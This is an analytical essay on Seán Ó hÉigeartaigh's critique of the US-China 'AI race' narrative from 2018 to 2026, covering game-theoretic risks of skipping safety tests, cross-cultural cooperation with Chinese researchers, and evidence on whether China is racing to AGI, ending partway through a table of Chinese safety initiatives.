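# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on US-China AI competition, 2018 to 2026

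## 2018: The warning against calling AI development a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh researches the risks and governance of artificial intelligence at the University of Cambridge. He was executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, and later led a Cambridge programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. Since 2018 he has criticised the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one side will win and the other must lose.

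The narrative gained force in 2017. That July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *AGI* (2019), a set of slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the plan's aim of building "China's first-mover advantage" next to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. American technology executives and defence officials took the plan as a challenge. A Pentagon report had already warned that the United States might lose its technological superiority if China had access to the same technologies. In 2018 Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which stated in its final report three years later that the country "must win" the competition. A Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018, according to Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding.

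Much of the later argument relies on two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the second term in 2014. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his stronger wording, advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Anyone who believes that AGI will confer such an advantage has a reason to treat second place as worthless. The warning from Cambridge came five years before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the belief that AGI will confer a decisive advantage became popular in American policy circles only after that release.

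### The paper with Stephen Cave

In November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan, Ó hÉigeartaigh finished a short paper about this language with Stephen Cave, executive director of another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race to develop AI. The distinction matters because people could reduce any harm the narrative does by talking differently, but that would not stop an actual race.

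The authors write that talk of a race reflects "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals for global leadership. The "strategic advantage" in their title is a looser idea than Bostrom's, since people can speak of it without expecting world domination. They note that people used the language of a race sometimes in a military context and sometimes more broadly.

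The paper shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together the leading AI firms, sponsored the award (CSER, *Best Paper Award*, 2018).

### How talk alone does harm

Thilo Hagendorff's review of ethical guidelines for AI, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), draws on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to describe how people who think they are in a race come to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them from research and development. They also stop thinking of AI research as a cooperative global project, and precautions, cooperation and dialogue between research groups become less likely. Hagendorff holds that this happens whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

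Suppose a proposed safety rule would delay new AI systems by six months. Legislators would normally ask whether the rule prevents enough harm to justify the delay. But if they believed they were in a race, they would see the delay as helping the other side and stop considering the rule's merits, even if the other side wasn't racing.

American politics later supplied cases that fit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by arguing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI that year, called its safeguards onerous, and ordered a plan to sustain American dominance. These cases show politicians using the race as an argument against regulation, which is what the 2018 paper would lead one to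 expect. They are weaker evidence that the argument changed the outcome, since both men might have opposed the rules anyway. (AI companies came to use the same argument in their lobbying.)

Talking about a race can also cause one. One of the 2019 slides, under a heading about how an AGI race might emerge, includes the line "Beliefs matter". There are precedents in nuclear history. The United States began its atomic bomb project to beat Germany to the weapon, but by 1942 Germany had decided against a programme on that scale. In the late 1950s the United States built up its missile force to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. In both cases it built weapons to compete with an opponent that was mostly not racing.

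### Cutting corners on safety

The first danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh name in an actual race is that it rewards developers for skimping on safety and governance. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

Two equally capable developers, A and B, are building the same system. Whoever finishes first earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each can test its system thoroughly or skip the tests and finish sooner. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. A tested system is safe, but an untested one has a 20% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the winner's earnings.

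| Choice | A expects | B expects | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Only A skips | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Both skip | 40 | 40 | 20% |

A does better by skipping whether B tests (80 against 50) or skips (40 against nothing). B faces the same choice, so both skip. Each then expects 40 instead of the 50 they would get if both tested, and everyone else faces a one in five chance of an accident. A developer does better by skipping as long as the chance of an accident is below one half if its rival tests, or at any risk short of certainty if its rival skips.

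If the market instead has room for two, each developer earns 50 whichever finishes first. A developer that skips the tests risks its own 50 and gains nothing by being early, so its expected earnings fall to 40, and both developers test. The technology and the chance of an accident are the same as before, but the developers now think there can be more than one winner. "No room for many winners?" is another of the questions on Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides. The narrative affects the real race here, because people who hear often enough that only one side can win will act on the first set of payoffs, even when the second set is the true one.

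Formal models of the problem add detail to the same core. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers racing over many rounds. The fastest collects a small benefit each round and a much larger prize at the end. A developer can go faster by ignoring safety procedures, but it then risks a disaster that would make it lose everything it has earned so far. The paper uses a model because there was not yet enough data to study AI races directly. The example above is limited in the same way. It shows that sensible developers can end up skipping tests under certain payoffs, but finding out whether real companies face those payoffs would take data.

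### Conflict, and the trouble with winning

A race can also make war more likely, even if no one is careless. If two states both believe that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage, the state that is behind expects its rival to dominate it permanently, and becomes more certain of this as the rival gets closer to AGI. Attacking the rival's data centres, which would have been reckless a year earlier, starts to look less risky than waiting. The leading state can anticipate this, so it has reason to hide its progress or strike first.

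*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) later turned this into an argument against racing. The usual case for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, assumes that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival would then have every reason to stop the leader by force. Anyone who accepts these assumptions therefore has to accept that the race is extremely dangerous.

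Some evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the game's organisers, reports that states which fall behind frequently start a conflict near the end, to prevent an adversary from locking in its values and hegemony. The fighting made very strong safety work futile in those games. This suggests that the risk of war would remain even if nobody cut corners on safety. But a game shows what its players imagine governments would do, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing or Washington would act. It is better evidence that people whose side is falling behind can easily see the incentive to attack.

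Some scholars doubt that speed is the main danger. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether the greatest risk lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries about cut corners and conflict, while the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that faster development could help stability. If the ambiguous period is the dangerous one, there is some case for shortening it by moving quickly in a real race, but that is no reason to describe ordinary competition as a race.

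Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also see danger in a race won without a war, because victory would concentrate power in whichever group held the technology. The 2019 slides list "What if race is won?" as a concern, along with safety and fair deployment. Katzke and Futerman raise a similar worry about the United States, arguing that a race would undermine liberal democracy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes furthest and argues that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. These arguments all challenge the version of the race narrative in which all that matters is whether the right country comes first.

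### What researchers could do

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh first presented the paper at a conference created by two learned societies for computing and AI, and in it they explore what role the research community should play in responding to these risks. Researchers had some power because, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh note, companies were competing for a small pool of them. In 2015, several of the most prominent researchers had signed an open letter calling a military AI arms race a bad idea. Under the heading "What can we do now?", the 2019 slides list rhetoric first, then cooperation, models for sharing and openness, and engagement across the world.

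The two authors briefly propose replacing the race framing with ones that would foster collaboration and responsible progress by presenting powerful AI as a joint undertaking for the common good. The slides describe an ideal world in which AGI is a "globally cooperative venture", safe and under control, and people everywhere are convinced that they will share in its benefits. Ó hÉigeartaigh listed a joint development project and a global agreement on benefits as topics for discussion, and asked what would be "good enough" if the ideal proved out of reach.

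In the example of the two developers, better language solves the problem if the market has room for both and they have wrongly come to believe it doesn't. If only one can win, each still gains by skipping the tests, whatever they say about cooperation, and only an agreement that both can check and enforce will stop them. The slides move towards such agreements, while the 2018 paper is mainly about language. That language has also proved hard to change. In June 2026 Cambridge researchers were still contesting the race metaphor in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology of essays against the idea of a zero-sum arms race between two superpowers.

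### What the paper claimed about China

The paper objects to the effects of race rhetoric, so its argument depends very little on facts about China. The objection would stand whether China were racing as hard as it could or not at all. The paper cites China as an example of a state announcing ambitious goals, which slightly supports the race narrative because it shows that the rhetoric had some basis in reality.

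By 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished more sharply between present competition and a race to AGI. In his slides he described many competitions, for research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses, with different and changing leaders, and acknowledged that competition can drive innovation. He called AGI a "currently speculative future prospect" that might at some point seem imminent and set off a different dynamic. He left open whether China would take part in such a race. His 2025 claim that the US-China race is a "dangerous fiction" needs a kind of evidence that the 2018 paper does not provide and does not need for its own argument.

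### The racial content of the rhetoric

Kerry McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that critics of the "AI arms race" have focused on safety and international relations and paid little attention to the role of race. She finds two older ideas in American coverage. One is the "clash of civilisations", which presents China and the United States as opposed cultures and so makes cooperation look hopeless. The other is the "Yellow Peril", the Western fear of being overrun from Asia, which in the 1980s was directed at Japanese industry. She argues that the harm extends beyond policy to people, and points to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, in which 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

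The criticism applies to the 2018 paper, which McInerney cites among the existing critiques. The paper lists dangers to everybody, namely corner-cutting, weak governance and war, but leaves out the Chinese and Chinese American scientists who come under suspicion because of how others describe the competition. This omission does not undo the argument, and McInerney's first point even strengthens it by helping to explain why the race narrative persuades people on so little evidence. An audience that already thinks of the two countries as natural enemies will not ask for much proof that they are racing. The same point also makes the remedy harder, because a speaker can give up the word "race" and talk of partnership while still describing the Chinese as a people with whom no partnership could work.

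## 2019 to 2024: The case for working with Chinese researchers

In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh had urged researchers to present AI as a joint undertaking, and he soon began working towards that with colleagues in China. In July 2019 he helped convene a workshop on trust between cultures, with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several of the scholars knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants.

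The paper that drew on the workshop, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, came out in May 2020 in English and Chinese. In it, Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues ask what stops Europe and North America from cooperating with East Asia. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, both then at Cambridge, contributed equally. Their co-authors were Yang Liu of Cambridge, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhe Liu of Peking University.

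### Misunderstanding and disagreement

The authors' central claim is that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings between cultures undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreements. They accept that the two sides differ over values, but object that people assert these differences in broad terms and rarely check them. Unlike the 2018 paper, this one depends on facts about China.

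One example is the social credit system. The scholars cited in the paper describe a web of separate platforms, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores, whereas Western politicians and journalists had presented the system as a single Orwellian score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Many of the measures target fraud and corruption in local government. The authors still expect there to be real reasons for concern about the system, but they think people need an accurate picture of it before they can discuss its ethics.

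The second example is privacy. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for breaking data privacy standards, and Chinese scholars had been writing about privacy for years, yet Westerners often assume that China barely regulates the use of personal data. Chinese observers, for their part, tend to treat the West as if it were all America and so overlook how much European privacy law differs from American law. The app bans are good evidence that China restrains companies, but they show little about what the state itself collects, which is the main worry of many Western critics.

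Citing provisional findings from a Georgetown University research centre, the authors warn that widely reported US figures for Chinese public investment in AI research may be wrong by a factor of about ten. An error that large would matter to the race narrative, because American officials judge how hard China is competing partly by what it spends.

The wording of China's 2017 AI plan caused similar trouble. In some English translations, China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, told an audience in 2017 that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI". Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, read the phrase in the plan as "a" primary centre, one among several. She has an obvious interest in the gentler reading, but Chinese has no articles, so translators have to choose between "a" and "the". Anyone who reads Chinese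 can check this without relying on her.

These cases show that some misunderstandings inflate fear of China, but not how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding and how much from real conflict. Separating the two would require some way of measuring both. The paper lists China's use of AI to track the Uighur Muslim minority among the reasons for mistrust, along with American uses of AI in criminal justice. A Western reader who learned more about the tracking would probably trust Beijing less. Better information helps correct the mistakes, but the authors predict that deep disagreements will remain over the relationship between the individual and the state and over the links between civilian and military research.

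### Cooperating despite real differences

The authors give two reasons why such disagreements need not prevent cooperation. The first is that countries don't have to agree about everything. Cultures weigh trade-offs in healthcare differently, for instance, so each region can set its own standards for medical AI. Military AI does need agreement, because systems that react faster than people can judge might escalate a conflict that neither side wanted, and one country's restraint doesn't protect anyone if its rival shows none. The task is to work out which issues need international agreement and which don't.

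The other reason is that people can agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". The paper's example is human rights. Western philosophy and Buddhism differ greatly in how much importance they give the individual, but the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that both can support the same norms. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected to this approach because norms acceptable to everyone may be too thin to require anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm with several independent justifications is sturdier than one that rests on a single tradition.

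That answer works better for specific rules than for broad principles. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, in language close to that of Western documents. Miranda Gabbott, who interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh for a 2023 article about the paper, notes that China's surveillance of minorities shows how far it is from following these principles (Gabbott, *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*). Both governments can endorse a principle such as dignity without changing what they do, which is harder with a ban on a particular use of AI, provided someone can check compliance.

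The paper also cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement reached without settling fundamental ethical questions. That treaty is a poor precedent for the United States and China, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted it while they were enemies.

### Translations, exchanges and workshops

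The practical recommendations are for academics and their institutions:

- Build research projects that need both sides, such as comparing what people in different cultures hope and fear from AI.
- Translate important papers and policy documents, and do it well. English-speaking researchers miss far more Chinese work than Chinese researchers miss of theirs.
- Hold the leading conferences on different continents in turn, which spreads the cost of travel and the trouble with visas.
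- Set up joint and exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. The authors knew of only one international fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance, at the Berggruen China Institute.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng acted on some of this themselves. They launched a series of translations to bring influential papers and reports to a wider audience, as CSER announced when the paper came out. They also ran annual workshops that built on the paper. They co-chaired the third on 9 December 2022, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

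The paper acknowledges that even if academics and civil society groups agree on a framework, getting the most powerful states and firms to follow it will be "far from straightforward". It then cites precedents for influencing governments and large companies. American and Soviet arms control experts developed a common understanding of the nuclear problem that helped their governments cooperate. Ecologists did something similar for the ozone layer. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse footage, and Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract.

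The Cold War case supports the paper best because the experts worked across a hostile border. At Google, American employees put pressure on an American company, with some support from scholars abroad. This is weak evidence of what a joint Cambridge and Beijing workshop could do, and weaker evidence of whether employees of a Chinese company could protest against military work in the same way. The authors leave the problem of enforcement to later research.

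### Bletchley and the diplomacy of 2023 and 2024

By 2023, when US-China relations were poor, Ó hÉigeartaigh was citing the Cold War to defend contact with Chinese researchers. He told Gabbott that American and Soviet scientists had gone on "sharing perspectives all the way through" at the Pugwash conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear and other dangers, even when trust between their governments seemed remote. In the same interview he said that if there was a race, it was between US technology companies, and he worried that the need to stay ahead of China served to justify going too fast. The 2018 paper had been about the dangers of race rhetoric, and here he also suggested that US technology companies benefit from it.

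The British government publicly tested the case for contact that November, when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. In a letter quoted in Telecoms.com's *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she argued that Beijing had a fundamentally different attitude to AI and saw it as "a means of state control". This is the argument from irreconcilable values that the 2020 paper was meant to weaken. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China attended and, with the United States, signed a declaration that recognised the risks of advanced AI.

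In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, an opinion piece from just after the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh called Chinese participation "crucial" and found it heartening that China had come. He wrote that AI was a strategic priority in China and likely to advance rapidly there, and that China's rules on generative AI were among the most robust in the world. He wanted the next summits to work out which standards must be international and which each country could set for itself, as the 2020 paper had recommended. He also complained that most of the world had been absent. In The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, he described the declaration as a sign of international consensus but added that concrete steps still had to follow.

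Calling China's rules "robust" needs some care, because strict rules can serve several purposes, and China's also require AI models to censor political content. But one can support inviting China without admiring its rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, acknowledged that some of China's interests in AI diverged substantially from those of democracies, but still thought inviting China was the right decision.

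The two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. According to the Oxford study *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, they also agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear weapons control systems. This is the kind of narrow agreement on a shared danger that the 2020 paper said rivals could reach. Better mutual understanding may not have led to it, however, since each government has its own reasons to keep AI out of nuclear launches.

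The defence analyst Bill Drexel doubted that such cooperation would get far. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that American diplomats try to keep common problems such as climate change separate from the rivalry, but that in their experience China chronically uses those problems as leverage. This is a more serious difficulty for Ó hÉigeartaigh than Truss's objection. If Drexel is right, the two sides may understand each other and still fail to cooperate because one of them wants something in return. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty in response. The treaty shows that this obstacle doesn't always prevent cooperation, though Washington and Moscow both stood to gain from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

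### The objection about experts with state ties

In 2026 critics of cooperation turned their attention to the Chinese experts. On 29 April Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the US Capitol on the existential threat from AI. Two North American academics, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, took part, and Yi Zeng and Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan joined by video. Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe. Xue called the US-China race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed safety as an area for cooperation between the two countries (Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*).

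Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", in a post quoted in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Sam Lyman, formerly Bessent's chief speechwriter, made the case at length in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Lyman concludes that Xue and Zeng were promoting the Chinese government's position in an American debate. Xue is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs a government expert committee on AI governance. Zeng had written an article for the state newspaper *China Daily* echoing one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

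Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a more measured argument in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They see the panel as part of a Chinese diplomatic campaign to shape global AI rules, and they expect the country that sets the standards to give its companies an advantage.

None of these critics appears to name Ó hÉigeartaigh, but their objection applies to his method because Zeng was his co-author and his partner in the workshops. In the 2020 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors argue that two academics can collaborate even if each strongly criticises the other's government. They don't consider whether each is free to criticise his own. A Cambridge researcher can attack British policy in print at little risk, while one in Beijing has to be careful about criticising Chinese policy, so a joint statement may leave out whatever the Chinese authors couldn't safely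 sign. The 2019 workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which protects frank discussion by letting participants use what they hear without saying who said it, but the rule doesn't protect what they publish under their own names.

Lyman's facts about the two men's positions are serious, but he exaggerates what they did with those positions. He writes that Xue repeated his opposition to US chip controls on the Senate platform, two months after voicing it on Chinese state television. The television interview was in February 2025, fourteen months before the panel, and Xue doesn't mention the controls in Pekingnology's transcript. Neither Xue nor Zeng asks the United States to stop building data centres, the policy Lyman's report is mainly about.

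The best reply to the objection is that the ties are real but help make the exchange useful, because anyone who hopes to influence Chinese policy has to talk to people the Chinese government listens to. Soviet scientists at Pugwash weren't independent of their state either. Sanders answered his critics similarly, telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down together too (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). About two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Even Lyman allows that the two countries may one day have to negotiate over safety.

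How far to trust a speaker with state ties then depends on the claim. Many Western scientists share Zeng's warning about superintelligence, and they can judge it on its merits. In March 2024 Zeng and Xue signed a statement in Beijing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human control, which would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. But Xue's remark about the race is partly a claim about what China is doing, and he advises the Chinese government, so his word alone can't settle it.

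## 2025: The claim that China is not racing to AGI

Xue Lan's statement at the Capitol could not settle whether China is racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already argued from evidence, in two 2025 texts, that it is not. He wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* alone, and it later became a chapter in Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2026), a collection to which Yi Zeng also contributed. He wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* for The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who studies China's AI strategy.

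In 2018 he warned that race rhetoric does harm whether or not anyone is racing. In 2025 he added that China was not racing to AGI. This makes the case against the race narrative stronger but also easier to refute, because the new claim would stop being true if Chinese policy changed.

### What a race would require

"A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in a passage quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). For China to be in that race, its leaders would have to believe superintelligence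 is attainable, expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, and commit the state's resources to getting there first. Wanting good AI, or wanting to sell more of it than the Americans do, would not be enough.

He hedges more than his title suggests. He writes that the narrative began as a fiction and "in significant regards remains" one, and he aims this criticism at its "stronger forms". He and Loke accept that competition between the US and China is inevitable for now. He does see a race to AGI, but between companies, most of them American.

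### What Chinese policy aims at

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that Beijing mainly wants AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. In 2024 two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, released models that the article ranks with the best Western ones. Beijing then pushed harder for adoption, through a programme called the AI+ Initiative. One would expect a government bent on AGI to back the labs that had just caught up instead.

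Transformer reports that the programme's blueprint doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A lead in such technologies can matter a great deal, though a decisive strategic advantage is supposed to be permanent. Steam power helped Britain dominate much of the world for a time, but other countries built engines too, and the dominance didn't last.

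The article also reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, because they see current methods as a promising step but probably not enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't name these advisers, but Transformer names two prominent scientists with similar doubts, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, who is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both argue that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. But Zhu leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, so he doubts the American route to AGI rather than the goal. Doubts about timing are also the part of the case most likely to become outdated, since advisers can change their minds when the models improve.

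The best evidence concerns computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major state investment resembling the Manhattan Project, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. The government has instead made plans to supply more of it to small and medium-sized firms as well as large ones. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so a government that wanted to reach AGI first would gather them in one place. Spreading them out helps adoption but slows any single large project.

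Rendall and colleagues agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh that China doesn't appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they add "at any rate in public". Another Manhattan Project could be secret, as the original was, though secrecy would be harder this time because it would need enormous data centres.

Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote Transformer's article, has also written a paper on the race narrative with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent confirmation. But other specialists read Chinese policy similarly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Liu that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

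### The companies that do want AGI

The headline of the Wire China article continues "but U.S. companies are", which compares a country with a group of firms. The United States had no Manhattan Project for AGI either when the article appeared, although a congressional commission had recommended one in 2024. If American companies can race without a state project, Chinese companies can too, so the lack of a state project doesn't settle whether China is racing.

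The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they are aiming for AGI. Transformer answers that these companies spend a fraction of what Western labs do. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison shows that Zhipu has less money, not that it has a different goal. It also leaves out Alibaba's investment, which doesn't depend on raising money from venture capitalists.

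The Chinese companies' models are nonetheless close behind. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a recent batch came within a few percent of the leading American models at about a tenth of the price. But Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money to spend. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it therefore wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on AGI and ever more computing power.

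A gap of a few percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers aren't competing at the frontier. But it is much better evidence of how closely they can follow than of whether they could lead.

The gap in computing power doesn't show whether China wants to race to AGI. It could mean either that China isn't racing or that it would like to but can't get the chips. The gap does leave China badly placed to win a race, whatever its intentions.

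The state also shows signs of growing interest. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer interprets this as cautious wording that commits the government to no specific approach, which seems right. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. One line in a long plan doesn't make it a priority, but it does bring AGI into the country's main planning document.

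Amadori and colleagues had already pointed to two other signs in 2025. The Bank of China had announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and China had reportedly told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or be used as bargaining chips. The money could fund adoption just as well as AGI. The travel advice is a small step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues associate with the nuclear arms race and do not yet see in AI.

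Taken together, the evidence supports the claim about the Chinese state much better than it would support the same claim about Chinese companies.

### Racing without aiming at AGI

A state can race without aiming at AGI if the race is for something else. Several officials in the Trump administration don't expect AGI soon and have redefined what winning means. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a contest over diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy or across the world, and China is certainly competing in it. It promotes adoption at home, and its companies give away models that, in Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's judgement, have set the global standard for open-source performance.

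China may even have chosen the more important contest, that of putting AI to use. Asia Society argues that when good models are as cheap as the recent Chinese ones, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best.

This doesn't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, because the race he disputes is one whose winner gains lasting dominance. A related objection, in a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is that the race metaphor suggests a finish line and a loser. Two countries competing over diffusion can both grow richer, and a lead may not last. Asia Society notes that the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. A lead in infrastructure or technical standards could last longer, because these are harder to switch than a chatbot, but it would still fall far short of permanent dominance over all rivals.

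The distinction is less reassuring in practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects some people in each country to push for AGI while others dismiss it as fantasy but still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology. He writes that the second group's reasons will appear to justify "at least some of the same actions". A data centre that China builds to serve its factories could also train a frontier model. China could come close to AGI without aiming for it, and an American official watching the construction would have trouble telling whether AGI was the goal.

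### How the belief could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. American officials who believe China is racing restrict its access to chips, loosen rules at home and declare that they are seeking dominance. Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as something like electricity then see their main rival treating it as a decisive weapon. They may conclude that the Americans know something they don't, or that the risk of being wrong is too great, and start the project that the Americans feared. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative becomes widely accepted.

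A little evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it shows how American rhetoric could weaken the position of Chinese people who favour caution.

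The self-fulfilling prophecy would be hard to test. If China stays out of the race, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the race was a fiction, and if China joins, he can say that talk of a race caused it to. But progress in AI could persuade Beijing to join even without American rhetoric. The line about AGI in the Five-Year Plan followed years of both race talk and rapid progress, so it can't show which mattered. That would depend on what Chinese leaders were told and what they feared, and very little of that is public.

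He describes another danger that would exist even if China did not join the race. He argues that deterrence and international agreements both become unstable if governments have very different ideas of what AI can do. He asks whether mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would perish, could have worked if leaders had held "vastly different conceptions of the destructive capacity of nuclear weapons". Washington might see a Chinese data centre as a mortal threat while Beijing saw it as industrial equipment, and Beijing would then not know how close it was to a crisis.

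Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter when they suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Leaders who dismiss it are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

### Does China ignore safety?

People who say the US and China are racing to AGI often also claim that China has little intention of regulating AI, so any American restraint would hand the future to a reckless rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke respond with a list of Chinese initiatives, four of which are most relevant here.

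| Initiative | What had happened by 2025 | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | The State Council had been working on one since mid-2023 | No, it had not passed |
| Oversight system | The 2024 Resolution, a reform programme drafted by Xi Jinping and other Politburo members, proposed an "AI security oversight system" | No, it was a proposal |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Leading scientists and policy experts launched it in February 2025 with government support, as a counterpart to the safety institutes of other countries | No, it proposed international cooperation |
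| AI Governance Action Plan | Premier Li Qiang announced it at the 2025 World AI Conference | No, it called for global solidarity and technical standards |

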